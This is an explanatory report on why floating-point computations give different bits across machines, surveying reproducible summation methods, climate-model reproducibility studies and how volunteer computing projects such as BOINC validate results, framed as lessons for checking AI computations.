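# Numerical Reproducibility in Climate Modeling and High-Performance Computing, and Its Lessons for Checking AI Computations

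## Why the same program gives different numbers on different computers

Numerical reproducibility is the extent to which a program returns the same numbers when someone reruns it, on the same computer or a different one. Programs that use only whole numbers usually do, but simulations of the physical world often don't. When a laboratory moves a climate model to a new supercomputer, the output typically differs from the old output in only the last digits at first, then by much more later in the run, even though the source code is the same. Climate modelers have argued since at least the 1990s about which of these differences matter. People who check artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face the same problem, because training or running a neural network also involves a long series of rounded calculations spread over many processors.

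### Rounding, and why order matters

Computers hold most fractional and very large numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Nearly every processor follows a standard called IEEE 754, named after the engineers' association that maintains it. In the current edition (IEEE, 2019), the half, single and double formats have 11, 24 and 53 binary digits of precision, or roughly 3, 7 and 16 decimal digits. The exact result of an operation often has more digits than that, so the processor rounds. It must return the number in the format that is nearest to the exact result or, if two are equally near, the one whose last digit is even.

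Double precision has no room for 10^16 + 1. Between 2^53 (about 9.007 × 10^15) and 2^54, neighboring double-precision numbers lie 2 apart, so 10^16 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 10^16 and 10^16 + 2, and the tie rule picks 10^16. Writing ⊕ and ⊖ for addition and subtraction with rounding,

$$(10^{16} \oplus 1) \ominus 10^{16} = 0, \qquad (10^{16} \ominus 10^{16}) \oplus 1 = 1.$$

The exact answer is 1 both times. In mathematical terms, floating-point addition is not associative: the grouping of the terms can change the sum.

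Under IEEE's rules, a single operation on the same operands with the same settings still gives the same result on every conforming machine, so each one returns 0 for the first expression and 1 for the second. Two machines give different results when they carry out different operations, or the same operations in a different order, for the same line of source code.

The differences usually start small. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, summed lists of random numbers in double precision, then shuffled each list and summed it again. The two sums differed by about 2 × 10^-15 for a list of a hundred numbers and by 2 to 4 × 10^-13 for lists of a million. Even differences this small can make a test fail, since some tests that come with CP2K, a quantum chemistry program, have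 tolerances as low as 10^-14.

The relative error is much larger in sums where large terms cancel. Demmel, Nguyen and Ahrens (2015), in *Cost of Floating-Point Reproducibility*, added a million values of a sine wave over one full period, whose positive and negative halves cancelled almost perfectly. Ordinary summation gave a relative error of 1.0, meaning the error was as large as the answer. On a million random numbers between 0 and 1, the relative error was only 3 × 10^-15. The two cases differ in their condition number, Σ|x| / |Σx|, which is 1 when all terms have the same sign and was 1.9 × 10^19 for the sine wave.

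### Sources of difference

Parallel reductions cause much of this variation. A reduction combines many numbers into one, such as a sum. When many processors each compute part of a sum, the machine merges their partial sums. If it merges them as they arrive, the order depends on tiny delays. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran one such sum ten times on an ordinary processor, with the same program and data, and got five different results, from 2.3542548638889717 × 10^-7 to 2.3542548638889731 × 10^-7. A version that added the numbers in a fixed order gave 2.3542548638889725 × 10^-7 all ten times.

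On graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, a common shortcut lets thousands of threads add to one shared total in whatever order they are ready. Programmers often assume that the resulting variation is bell-shaped, or Gaussian, noise. The same team tested this and found it true for one way of using the shortcut and false for another. They could not explain the second pattern because the chip maker NVIDIA keeps the details of its scheduler private. It is therefore risky to assume Gaussian noise when setting a tolerance.

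Two machines can also produce different sums when each always adds in the same order, because the order can differ between them. Demmel and colleagues list the factors that change it: the number of nodes, the shape of the tree in which the nodes merge their sums, the number of cores per node, how many values one instruction handles, and how the data is arranged. The IEEE standard allows an implementation to add the terms of a reduction in any order or use a wider format for intermediate results. Some algorithms return the same sum in any order, but they are slower.

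Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, regroup arithmetic too. *Keeping Science on Keel When Software Moves* (Ahn, Baker and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical case, in which a compiler rewrites a loop so that each instruction handles several numbers at once. If the loop doesn't divide evenly into these batches, the leftover terms need an extra step, and the grouping depends on where the compiler puts that step. The effects can go far beyond the last digit. Reasonable optimization settings changed a result from MFEM, a library for engineering simulations, by as much as 190%. Laghos, a fluid simulation, produced negative densities after a single iteration when compiled with one vendor's compiler at a high optimization level.

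Programmers accept these risks for speed. In one MFEM example, Ahn and colleagues could get a 9.4% speedup over a standard compilation with bit-for-bit identical results, or 39.6% if they accepted a small variation. Programming languages do little to help. *Reproducible floating-point results* (2024), a paper for a C++ standards panel, states that C++ does not support reproducible programming.

A subtler choice for the compiler is whether to use the fused multiply-add (FMA), a hardware instruction that computes a × b + c with one rounding instead of two. For example, if a = 1 + 2^-30 in double precision, its exact square is 1 + 2^-29 + 2^-60, but rounding drops the last term, so the computer stores p = 1 + 2^-29. Computing a × a − p with a separate multiplication and subtraction then gives 0. The FMA doesn't round the product before subtracting, so it returns 2^-60. Whitehead and Fit-Florea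 use a calculation of this form in *Floating Point and IEEE-754 Compliance for NVIDIA GPUs* to show that the FMA improves accuracy by keeping digits that rounding would discard. NVIDIA builds the instruction into its GPUs, and the IEEE standard has included it since 2008.

FMA can make one step more accurate without making the overall result more accurate. Ahn and colleagues give the example of ab + ac, which should be zero when b = −c but may not be with FMA. Reproducibility requires only that results match, whether or not they are accurate. In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model so that outsiders can recheck its training bit for bit. They note that compilers fuse operations opportunistically and choose differently for different chips.

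Results can also differ because a library or the processor has to approximate functions such as sine, exponential and logarithm. A function is correctly rounded if it returns the exact mathematical value rounded to the format, which leaves only one possible answer for a given rounding rule. The standard requires correct rounding for basic arithmetic, but, as *When Double Rounding is Correct* (2026) explains, most languages do not guarantee it for functions such as e^x. Two very accurate libraries can therefore disagree in the last digit. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* gives an old example in which PCs running Linux returned different sines for the same number, about 109 billion. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025) found that, of the functions it tested in the Julia language, only the square root was correctly rounded.

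This source of difference is shrinking. In August, Zimmermann's *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* (2026) reported more correctly rounded functions in two widely used free libraries, and optional ones in Intel's. In *Ziv*, Lee, Hwang and Lee (2026) expect the next IEEE standard to require correct rounding for core functions. In *Correctly Rounded Functions For Vector Applications*, Anderson, Cornea and colleagues (2026) of Intel say only that the revision planned for 2029 might do so. In their tests on an Intel server processor, correctly rounded single-precision functions ran on average at 0.42 times the speed of slightly less accurate ones. On a GPU with weak double-precision hardware, they ran at about a fifth of the speed.

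Number precision affects results more directly. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,217 in double precision but 16,777,216 in single precision. A program that mixes formats can therefore give a different answer when a library or compiler picks a different format for an intermediate step. Donaghy and colleagues found that Apple's GPUs replace the numbers closest to zero with zero, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default. They also had to replace the random number generators, because each platform produces a different sequence from the same seed.

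Some differences come from bugs. A program that reads memory before writing to it gets whatever is already there, which can vary with the compiler or the machine. Massonnet, Ménégoz and colleagues (2020), in *Replicability of the EC-Earth3 Earth system model*, suspect a bug of this kind in EC-Earth 3.1, a climate model developed by a group of European institutions. When they ran it on supercomputers in Reading and Barcelona, the salinity of the Southern Ocean already differed on the first simulated day, partly in long bands that lined up suspiciously with the model's grid. They guess that the code for river runoff fails to declare an array properly, so that each compiler fills it with its own default values. They did not trace the fault, but they could never run this version with a compiler option that stops the program at errors such as division by zero, which also points to a bug.

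### From the last digit to the weather

In many programs a last-digit difference stays near the last digit. A climate model magnifies it, because the atmosphere is chaotic: two simulations that start almost alike drift apart exponentially. Massonnet and colleagues put the doubling time of such errors at two to three days. With a starting difference δ₀ and a doubling time T, the difference after time t is roughly

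$$\delta(t) = \delta_0 \, 2^{t/T},$$

until it is as large as the difference between two unrelated days of the same season. A difference of 10^-4 degrees needs about 13 doublings to reach one degree, which takes four to six weeks. At that rate a relative difference of 10^-16 would need 53 doublings, or more than three months.

Runs of real models can diverge much faster, because their code is full of thresholds. If a rounding error leaves the humidity just below the value at which the model makes rain in one run and just above it in the other, only one run gets a shower, and the difference between them is then much larger than a rounding error. The weather at some places on the grid can diverge this way within days.

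The long-run statistics can survive all this. A one-line equation shows how:

$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n), \qquad 0 < x_0 < 1.$$

Small differences double at each step on average, so two sequences that start 10^-16 apart look unrelated after fifty or sixty steps. Yet for almost every starting value, the long-run average of x is exactly 1/2. Climate is also a long-run average. After the first few months of a simulation, the temperature on a particular day is useless for comparing two machines, but the average of twenty Januaries may work well. This holds only if both machines are still solving the same equations, because a bug or a wrong setting can also shift the average.

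### Three properties, none of them correctness

R(x, e, k) denotes the bits that a program returns on its k-th run with input x in environment e. The environment covers the machine, compiler, libraries and number of processors.

- Determinism: R(x, e, j) = R(x, e, k) for all runs j and k. The same program gives the same bits each time on the same machine with the same software.
- Bitwise reproducibility: R(x, e, j) = R(x, e′, k) for any two environments e and e′ in a stated set. The bits stay the same even when the machine, the number of processors or the order of work changes.
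- Statistical consistency: a stated statistical test, with a stated false alarm rate (how often it rejects a sound run), cannot tell two sets of runs apart, though their bits differ.

Donaghy and colleagues stress that the "deterministic mode" of common AI software provides only determinism. Their library aims for bitwise reproducibility across a range of hardware that includes ordinary processors and NVIDIA and Apple GPUs. Without special precautions, results may be reproducible on only a single configuration. According to Ahn and colleagues, the Community Earth System Model, a widely used American climate model, repeats its output exactly only if the code, settings, starting data, machine, compiler, communication library and processor count all stay fixed, among other things.

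A test of statistical consistency can miss real differences between machines. Massonnet and colleagues compared five runs of twenty simulated years from each machine, and calculated that their test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when the two averages are at least two standard deviations apart. Two machines whose results differ modestly could therefore easily pass.

Correctness is a separate property, which describes how close the result is to the true answer to the problem the program is supposed to solve. The expression (10^16 ⊕ 1) ⊖ 10^16 gives the same wrong answer, bit for bit, on every conforming machine. EC-Earth 3.1 is a larger example, but a weaker one because it was deterministic without being bitwise reproducible. Two one-year runs on the same machine agreed in every bit, but between the two machines, 4 of the 13 climate variables failed the test, and the average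 winter sea ice around Antarctica differed by more than twice the spread among runs on either machine. Repeating the run in Barcelona would only have reproduced the faulty result.

By contrast, the newer EC-Earth 3.2 passed the test on all 13 variables. The team ran it on the same two machines, with different compiler versions, processor counts and rounding settings. For air temperature, 1% of grid points showed a difference, where chance alone would produce about 5%. The team tested only the climate, but the bits almost certainly differed too, so a bitwise comparison would have rejected a result that was sound as far as the test could detect.

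A difference between two answers does not show which one is better. Ahn and colleagues note that an optimized program may well come closer to what the scientist meant. In practice, modelers pick a trusted machine and compare everything else with it, which measures only agreement with that machine.

Researchers in this field define the same words differently. Massonnet and colleagues follow definitions that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, used at the time. A result was "repeatable" if the same people could obtain it again under the same conditions, "replicable" if different people could do so under the same conditions, and "reproducible" if different people could do so under different conditions. Later in 2020 the association swapped the meanings of the last two words. Demmel and colleagues call a result reproducible only if its bits are identical whatever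 the hardware. So two authors can agree on the facts even though one calls a model replicable and the other calls it irreproducible. From here on, this report uses "bitwise reproducibility" and "statistical consistency" instead of "replicability" and "reproducibility", and uses "rerun" to mean repeating a computation to check a result that someone else reported.

If a rerun matches the original result in every bit, the checker has strong evidence that the reported computation gives the reported numbers. If it does not match, the cause may be a different order of addition, a newer sine function, an array that nobody initialized, a faulty chip, or a false report. Colleagues who share code and machines usually have time to find out which. A mismatch is harder to interpret when the two parties own different hardware and have reasons to distrust each other.

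## Sums that do not depend on order

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition, but a programmer can remove this cause of mismatches by changing how the program adds. For example, a toy machine might keep three significant digits and round after every addition. If it adds 512, 0.6 and 0.6 from left to right, it rounds 512.6 to 513, then 513.6 to 514. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.2 and then 513.2, which it rounds to 513.

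The machine can instead count in tenths, using whole numbers. The terms become 5120, 6 and 6, which add up to 5132 in any order because whole-number addition involves no rounding. Rounding once at the end gives 513. However, the running total needs four digits, one more than the machine's ordinary numbers have.

Double-precision numbers need far more room because they range in size from about 5 × 10^-324 to 1.8 × 10^308. An integer that counts in units of the smallest number needs about 2,100 binary digits to hold the largest, but a processor normally handles 64 at once. Most of the methods below differ in how they avoid those extra digits or handle the extra work.

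### Binned summation

Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen's *Algorithms for Efficient Reproducible Floating Point Summation* (2020) describes an algorithm whose running total takes up only six double-precision numbers. The algorithm divides the digits of each term among bins, which are ranges of exponents that stay the same for every sum. Their library of reproducible linear algebra routines, ReproBLAS, uses this method.

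A decimal version shows the idea. Let each bin hold two digits: one bin for thousands and hundreds, the next for tens and units, and the next for tenths and hundredths. The program keeps only two bins, starting with the one that holds the leading digits of the largest term. To add 4731, 6.28 and 0.57, it splits each term among the bins, rounding to the nearest whole count each time:

| Term | Hundreds | Units | Hundredths |
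|---|---|---|---|
| 4731 | 47 | 31 | 0 |
| 6.28 | 0 | 6 | 28 |
| 0.57 | 0 | 1 | −43 |

The program adds up the first two columns and drops the third. The result is 47 hundreds and 38 units, or 4738, while the exact sum is 4737.85.

Now suppose two processors share the work and one has only the two small terms. Its highest bins, units and hundredths, hold 7 and −15. The other processor has 47 hundreds and 31 units. When they merge, the program lines up the bins and drops the hundredths, and the units come to 31 + 7 = 38. The total is 4738 again. Any other order or division of the work would give the same total, because a term's share of each bin depends only on that term, whole counts add exactly, and the largest term, which determines which bins to keep, is the same in any order.

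For double precision, Ahrens and colleagues recommend bins of 40 binary digits, which makes 52 bins in all, and they keep three. For each of these the program stores a running total T and a carry count, hence the six numbers. It splits the terms with ordinary floating-point operations. If u is the value of a bin's lowest digit, T starts at 1.5 × 2^52 u, a size at which neighboring double-precision numbers are exactly u apart. Adding a term r to T therefore rounds r to a multiple of u:

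$$S = T \oplus r, \qquad q = S \ominus T, \qquad r' = r \ominus q.$$

Here q is the slice of r that belongs in this bin, and r′ is the remainder, which goes on to the next bin. S becomes the new running total. Both subtractions are exact, so the program loses nothing until it discards what is left after the third bin.

If r lies exactly halfway between two multiples of u, the direction of rounding depends on which terms came before. The program avoids this by setting the last binary digit of r to 1 for the first addition, which moves r off the halfway point.

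The running total, T, must also stay close to its starting value, or the spacing of the numbers around it would change. No slice is larger than 2^39 u, so the program only needs to check T once every 2,048 terms. If T is too far from its starting value, the program moves 2^50 u out of it and adjusts the carry count by one. With these carries, the six numbers can hold the sum of at least 2^64 terms.

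The program merges two processors' results as in the decimal example. It lines up the bins, drops the ones that are now too low, and adds the running totals and the carry counts. These additions are exact, so processors can merge in any order, and one round of merging is enough. Finally, the program combines the six numbers into one, always in the same order.

For n terms x_j, the computed sum S satisfies

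$$\left|S - \sum x_j\right| < n\,2^{-80}\max|x_j| + 7\varepsilon\left|\sum x_j\right|, \qquad \varepsilon = 2^{-53}.$$

The corresponding bound for ordinary summation is nε Σ|x_j|. For a million numbers between −1 and 1, the first term of the binned bound is about 8 × 10^-19 and the second is about 8 × 10^-16 times the magnitude of the sum, while the ordinary bound can be as large as 10^-4. For the sine wave, Demmel and colleagues measured a relative error of 1.0 with ordinary summation and 1.5 × 10^-15 with reproducible summation.

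The result is still an approximation. Ahrens and colleagues give the example of adding X, X, 1, −X and −X, where X is close to the largest number that the format can hold. The correct sum is 1. Ordinary addition returns plus or minus infinity, "not a number", 0 or 1, depending on the order. Binned summation returns 0 every time, because the 1 lies far below the bins it keeps.

Two programs that use binned summation need the same bin width, number of bins and final step to guarantee the same sum. Ahrens and colleagues warn that different rules for ties can also change the sum. If only some of the machines replace results near zero with zero, Ahrens and colleagues recommend placing the lowest bin above that range so that this difference doesn't affect the sum.

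### What binned summation costs

Ordinary summation takes one addition per term, while the binned method takes about nine floating-point operations and three bitwise operations. Seven of the nine split the term, and the other two keep track of the largest absolute value. The 2019 edition of the IEEE standard defines an operation that returns a sum and its rounding error. A processor that did this in one instruction could split each term in three operations instead of seven.

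The slowdown is usually much smaller than the operation count suggests. A long sum does little arithmetic for each number it reads, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for memory and can do extra work in the meantime. Ahrens and colleagues cite experiments that Demmel and Nguyen published in 2015, in which a very similar algorithm took 1.2 to 1.6 times as long as conventional summation. Ahrens and colleagues ran no timings of their own for the 2020 paper.

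Demmel and colleagues also reported in 2015 that ReproBLAS ran about 8 times slower than code tuned for speed when all the data sat on one processor. The earlier figure showed a smaller slowdown because it compared ReproBLAS with a plain loop, which leaves idle much of a modern processor that tuned code would use. For someone who already used an optimized library, the factor of 8 was the more relevant figure in 2015.

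More recent measurements show a smaller slowdown. NVIDIA now offers a binned accumulator, with three bins by default, in its basic library for GPU programs. In March 2026 the company reported that the accumulator made large sums take 20 to 30% longer on an H200, a data-center GPU. It gives identical results on different NVIDIA GPUs, but programmers have to select it. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the library's default setting guarantees the same result only on the same GPU, because the library may split the data into different block sizes on different chip generations.

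### Fixing the order

The default setting takes a simpler approach, keeping ordinary addition and always adding in the same order. Intel's Conditional Numerical Reproducibility (CNR), an option in its Math Kernel Library, works this way on Intel's processors. It returns the same bits from run to run if the calls come from the same executable and use the same number of threads. Demmel and colleagues add that the instruction set and the alignment of the data in memory must also stay the same. In the previous section's terms, CNR provides determinism and a little more, but not bitwise reproducibility across machines.

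Ahrens and colleagues estimate that CNR at most doubles running time. Iakymchuk, Defour and colleagues (2016), in *Reproducible and Accurate Matrix Multiplication*, report that it made sums of large arrays 85 to 93% slower, which is within that limit if they mean 1.85 to 1.93 times the running time. But they report a three- to fourfold slowdown for matrix multiplication, which exceeds the limit. These figures are all at least six years old, and Intel has since changed both its library and its processors.

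A fixed order is harder to maintain when the data is spread across many processors. The program can merge partial sums along a fixed tree, but Demmel and colleagues expect this to require substantial communication between processors, and a different tree gives a different answer. They were also working on a compromise that cuts the data into blocks of fixed size, adds up each block with fast ordinary code, and uses reproducible summation only to combine the blocks. The result then no longer depends on the number of processors. But the code inside a block still has to add in the same order everywhere, so the compromise alone does not ensure that two kinds of chip will give the same result.

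AMD's *rocThrust bitwise reproducibility* describes a similar choice for AMD's GPUs. Several routines, such as those that compute running totals, give reproducible floating-point results only if the programmer selects a deterministic mode.

### Carrying extra digits

Another approach is to make the rounding errors so small that they rarely affect the final answer. Kahan summation keeps a second number that records what rounding has added or removed. On the toy machine, 512 + 0.6 gives 513, which is 0.4 too much. The program subtracts this 0.4 from the next term, 0.6, leaving 0.2, and 513 + 0.2 rounds to 513. The left-to-right sum now matches the sum in the other order.

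In *Fast, good, and repeatable*, Neuman, Dubois and colleagues tested ways of summing about a billion numbers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2019. On an Intel server processor, a plain one-at-a-time sum took 1.26 seconds and had a relative error of 8 × 10^-9. Kahan summation, which is more precise, took 3.6 seconds one number at a time, but 1.05 seconds with instructions that process four numbers at once and 0.69 seconds with eight. An ordinary sum using such instructions took 0.65 seconds, so the extra precision added little time.

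It did not make the results identical. The version that handled eight numbers at a time differed from the other two by a relative 1.4 × 10^-16, about one unit in the last digit, which is enough to fail a bitwise comparison.

More digits make such cases rarer but cannot rule them out. If the exact sum on the toy machine is very close to 513.5, one order may give 513.4999 and another 513.5001, which round to 513 and 514. Demmel and colleagues therefore call higher precision reproducible only "with high probability". The risk is greatest when large terms cancel. Jahns (2010), a programmer at the German Climate Computing Center, compared ways to make a model's sums independent of how processors divide the grid, and described sums in doubled precision as fast but with only limited guarantees against cancellation.

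### Exact sums

The toy machine's whole-number method works on real computers if the program sets aside enough memory. A long accumulator, or superaccumulator, is a fixed-point number wide enough to hold every digit that a floating-point number can have. The program adds each term at the right position without rounding, then rounds once at the end. Neal (2015) points out in *Fast Exact Summation Using Small and Large Superaccumulators* that serial and parallel programs must then give the same result, since the exact sum does not depend on order.

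Correctly rounded summation gives a stronger guarantee than binned summation, because each list of numbers has only one exact sum and therefore only one correctly rounded result. Two people can write programs for different chips and get the same bits without agreeing on bin widths or anything else about the method. In the example with X, X, 1, −X, −X, both programs would get 1.

For a long time programmers considered this too slow. The accumulator takes up a lot of memory, and each term has to go to a different place in it, which is awkward for processors that prefer to treat many numbers alike. Collange, Defour and colleagues (2015), in *Numerical Reproducibility for the Parallel Reduction on Multi- and Many-Core Architectures*, found a way around most of this work, which they and others later developed into a library called ExBLAS. Their program first adds terms into a short list of ordinary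 floating-point numbers, using a sequence of operations that recovers the exact rounding error of each addition:

$$r = a \oplus b, \quad z = r \ominus a, \quad s = (a \ominus (r \ominus z)) \oplus (b \ominus z).$$

The result r and the error s together equal a + b exactly. The program then adds the error to the next number in the list in the same way. It uses the long accumulator only if an error remains after the last number. The accumulator consists of 64-bit integers, each with 56 bits for the sum and 8 spare bits for carries. Finally, the processors merge their accumulators, and the program rounds the total.

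Collange and colleagues tested the method on Intel desktop and server processors, Intel's Xeon Phi, and AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. For large sums, it took no longer than an ordinary sum, even when the largest and smallest terms were up to 90 orders of magnitude apart. The short list handles most such terms, and the extra arithmetic uses units that an ordinary sum leaves idle. They also quote Intel's warning that it could not ensure matching bits between its Xeon and Xeon Phi chips, even for serial code, a problem their method removes for sums.

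### Integers in ocean models

Climate modelers use a compromise between a full accumulator and ordinary integers. Hallberg and Adcroft (2014), in *An order-invariant real-to-integer conversion sum*, represent each number r by N integers a_0 to a_{N−1} of 64 bits each:

$$r = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} a_i\, 2^{(i-N/2)M}.$$

The program starts with the highest integer. It divides r by that integer's unit, keeps the whole part, subtracts that many units from r and goes on to the next integer. If M = 46, each integer uses 46 bits for digits and has 17 left for carries. Up to 131,071 processors can then add their integers without overflow and without passing carries during the sum. Standard communication software already adds integers across processors, so the method needs no special merging routine.

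When the program converts the sum back to floating point, the result can depend on how the integers represent it. Two hundreds and 80 units is the same number as three hundreds and −20 units, but a machine with few digits may round the two forms differently. The program therefore first rewrites the integers so that they all have the same sign, which leaves only one possible form.

With N = 6 and M = 46, the method covers magnitudes from about 3 × 10^-42 to 3 × 10^41. Hallberg and Adcroft note that this range would hold both the mass of an electron and the mass of the sun in kilograms. Unlike binned summation, which adapts its range to the largest term, this method fixes the range in advance. It drops digits below the range identically in every order of summation, and a term above the range causes an overflow that the program has to catch.

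Hallberg and Adcroft timed 24,000 sums of a grid with 64,800 values on a Cray supercomputer:

| Method | 72 cores | 648 cores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum, not reproducible | 0.98 s | 2.22 s |
| Integer sum, N = 3 | 10.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Integer sum, N = 6 | 21.1 s | 8.1 s |
| Sending all values to one processor (extrapolated) | 3,247 s | 1,800,000 s |

On 72 cores the integer sum took 10 to 20 times as long as the ordinary one. On 648 cores the slowdown fell to a factor of two to four, because each processor had less to add and communication, which takes about the same time for both methods, made up more of the total. The last row shows why a reproducible method that gathers everything in one place is impractical on a large machine. In a full climate model, which computes few global sums, Hallberg and Adcroft found the extra time their method took almost undetectable.

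The modelers also got a better test for bugs. An ocean model should neither create nor destroy water or salt, but with ordinary sums, the rounding error in a very large total hides a small leak. Subtracting the integer sums of successive states before converting back to floating point lowered the apparent loss by up to three orders of magnitude, to 1 part in 10^18. The simulated ocean was the same in both cases, so most of the apparent loss had come from how the totals were calculated.

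The method is still in use. The source code of MOM6, a current ocean model, cites the 2014 paper for its reproducing sums. The American climate model E3SM has a similar integer method, and MOAB, a software library for simulation grids, includes a C++ translation of it in *IntegerReprosum.hpp*. According to the file's documentation, the sum has the same bits regardless of the number of processes, the order of the values on each process, or how the grid is divided.

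Shorter number formats make exact sums easier. Ahrens and colleagues calculate that half-precision numbers span only 40 binary digits, so a program can add at least 8,192 of them in an ordinary double-precision variable without rounding. This method does not work for bfloat16, a 16-bit format with as wide a range as single precision. Bins made of bfloat16 numbers would hold only 512 terms, so Ahrens and colleagues suggest single-precision bins instead.

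### Matrix multiplication

The low overheads above are for sums, but much of scientific computing, like most of AI, consists of multiplying matrices. Each entry of the resulting matrix is a dot product, which is a sum of products of pairs of numbers. A program can make a dot product reproducible by rounding each product in the standard way and adding the results with any of the order-independent methods. To compute the dot product exactly, it must also keep the rounding error of each product. The FMA instruction can recover that error, as it recovered the 2^-60 in the earlier example, unless the numbers are too close to zero.

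Binned summation slows matrix multiplication much more than it slows a plain sum, because matrix multiplication reuses its data. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations on only 3n² numbers. When n is 3,000, that is 2,000 operations per number, so a well-written program rarely waits for memory, and extra arithmetic adds directly to the running time. An ordinary program needs one FMA for each pair of numbers. With binned summation, each pair would need a multiplication, nine more floating-point operations and three bitwise ones. Demmel and colleagues found that ReproBLAS slowed matrix multiplication by more than the factor of 8 it slowed local sums.

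Memory is another constraint, because fast matrix programs work on small tiles of the result and keep them in the processor's fastest memory. A binned running total takes six numbers instead of the usual one, a size Ahrens and colleagues chose with tiles in mind. A long accumulator for double precision takes 76 words, and Iakymchuk and colleagues had to reuse the same accumulators for several entries of the result when they built an exact matrix multiplication for GPUs. They tested it on an NVIDIA Tesla K20c and an AMD Radeon HD 7970.

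They compared its speed with that of their own ordinary matrix program instead of NVIDIA's. They explain that NVIDIA's program uses the chip so fully that it leaves no room for the extra work. The comparison therefore understates how much speed a user of the fastest available library would lose.

Matrix multiplication may not need a method that gives the same result in every order. The program decides in advance how to divide the matrices, so the order varies less than in a sum that merges results as they arrive. Demmel and colleagues made this point in 2015 when they proposed fixed blocks. On two machines of the same kind, fixing the order is likely to take less computation than using an order-independent method. Two different kinds of machine would have to follow the same order, which may suit only one of them.

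### The rest of the program

A reproducible sum guarantees the same output only for the same terms. That can be enough when the same executable runs on more processors of the same machine, because the order in which terms are added may be the only thing that changes. Hallberg and Adcroft mention an ice-sheet model whose solver depends on global sums. With their method, the model's results no longer changed with the number of processors.

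Moving to another machine can change more than the order of addition. If a different sine function or use of FMA changes the terms, even an exact sum will carry that difference into the result. The compiler can also break the summation. In ordinary algebra (T + r) − T equals r, so a compiler allowed to rearrange arithmetic may delete the step that splits a term among the bins. Ahrens and colleagues say that moving a program to a machine with a different compiler and math libraries is outside the scope of their work.

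In *Designing Bit-Reproducible Portable High-Performance Applications*, Arteaga, Fuhrer and Hoefler (2014) examine the basic operations of scientific programs and identify reductions and transcendental functions, such as sines and exponentials, as the two main sources of difference. They propose portable methods for both and conclude that a broad range of scientific applications can be bitwise reproducible.

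Programmers have since tried their functions on newer hardware. In *Bit-reproducibilty on GPU-accelerated Fortran* (2026), LoicReynier, a developer of fluid simulations, reported identical bits from Intel, GNU, NVIDIA and AMD compilers. The tests covered only the functions, on x86 and ARM processors, three generations of NVIDIA GPUs and an AMD GPU. The functions ran three to four times slower than standard ones, and the compilers had to leave FMA off. LoicReynier had a similar problem with sums across processors and had not yet tried Arteaga and colleagues' proposed solution.

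Other parts of a program can also change the bits. The documentation of Breeze.jl, an atmosphere model, warns that threads may draw random numbers in a different order in each run, even with a fixed seed. Some settings of a popular library for Fourier transforms can give inconsistent results.

Removing all of these differences has drawbacks beyond slower sums and sines. In a talk on climate simulations, Ludwig (2019) argued that bitwise reproducibility rules out optimized libraries, high levels of compiler optimization, and load balancing (moving work from busy processors to idle ones). Order-independent sums weaken the objection about load balancing, because moving a term to another processor no longer changes the total, but they don't address the other two. Ludwig also doubted that the effort would be worthwhile, because another group will never have the same computer with the same libraries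 and compilers.

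## Checking results from volunteers' home computers

Volunteer computing is an extreme case of the problem Ludwig described, because the computers differ widely. A research project splits a large calculation into independent jobs and sends them over the internet to volunteers' idle computers and phones. Most such projects use BOINC, a free platform that a team at the University of California, Berkeley began developing in 2002. In the paper *BOINC*, the team's leader, Anderson (2018), counted about 700,000 active devices, which delivered 93 × 10^15 floating-point operations per second. Anderson estimated that renting about one ninetieth of that power from Amazon would have cost $42 million a year, while a typical project spent around $100,000.

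SETI@home, which searched radio telescope data for signals from other civilizations, began sending work to volunteers' computers in 1999. The volunteers were anonymous, and the project could not inspect their machines. *SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on the project, gives three reasons for wrong results: hardware errors in overclocked or overheated machines, bugs in particular versions of the program, and cheating. Volunteers earned credit, a kind of score, for completed jobs, and websites ranked them by it. Some volunteers bought computers with several GPUs to climb the rankings, and some hacked the system to get credit for work they had not done.

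### Two unrelated hosts

Some programs produce output that a project can check directly. In a physics simulation, for example, the total energy should stay constant. For other programs, BOINC relies on replication. The server sends the same job to two unrelated hosts (volunteers' computers). If their outputs agree, it accepts one of them as the official result and gives both volunteers credit. If the outputs disagree, or a host misses its deadline, the server sends the job to another host, repeating this until enough results agree or the job reaches a limit and fails.

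Einstein@Home, which looks for neutron stars in data from telescopes and gravitational-wave detectors, is one of the largest BOINC projects. *The Einstein@Home Search for Radio Pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 Discovery* (Allen, Knispel and colleagues, 2013) reports that the project required three matching results in its first year and two after that, always from computers with different owners. Each computer typically had two weeks to reply. If more than twenty results came back without a match, the system alerted the staff.

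Replication works because random faults rarely coincide. Suppose 3% of results are wrong and the faults are independent. Both copies of a job are then wrong with probability 0.03² = 0.0009, or less than one job in a thousand. Even then, the server accepts a wrong result only if the two wrong results match, which is very unlikely when the output contains hundreds of digits.

This reasoning fails when the answer is easy to guess. Most large numbers are not prime, so a cheater on a project that tests for primes could always return "not prime" and usually get credit. Anderson's remedy is to make the program also return some intermediate results, which a cheater cannot know without doing the calculation.

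Deciding what counts as agreement is harder, since two computers may return different bits even when both run the job correctly. BOINC's *Dealing with numerical discrepancies* offers project scientists three options: accept small differences, compare results only between similar machines, or change the program to eliminate the differences.

### Accepting small differences

Rounding differences between processors and libraries built up in SETI@home's Fourier transforms, so the server accepted two results if their frequencies agreed within 0.1 Hz and values such as signal power agreed within 1%. Korpela and colleagues report that this worked well. These tolerances also let the project use dozens of versions of its program, some written by volunteers, for many kinds of processor and GPU. Small errors mattered little because a later stage of the analysis looked for groups of detections, and astronomers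 are now observing the 200 best candidates again.

Einstein@Home's check is stricter. Each host returns a list of its 100 strongest candidate signals, with seven numbers for each. The server first checks that the numbers in each list are in the permitted ranges and the candidates are in the right order. Slightly less than 1% of results fail here. The server then compares lists from different hosts and requires most values to agree within 1 part in 100,000. Slightly less than 0.5% fail at this stage.

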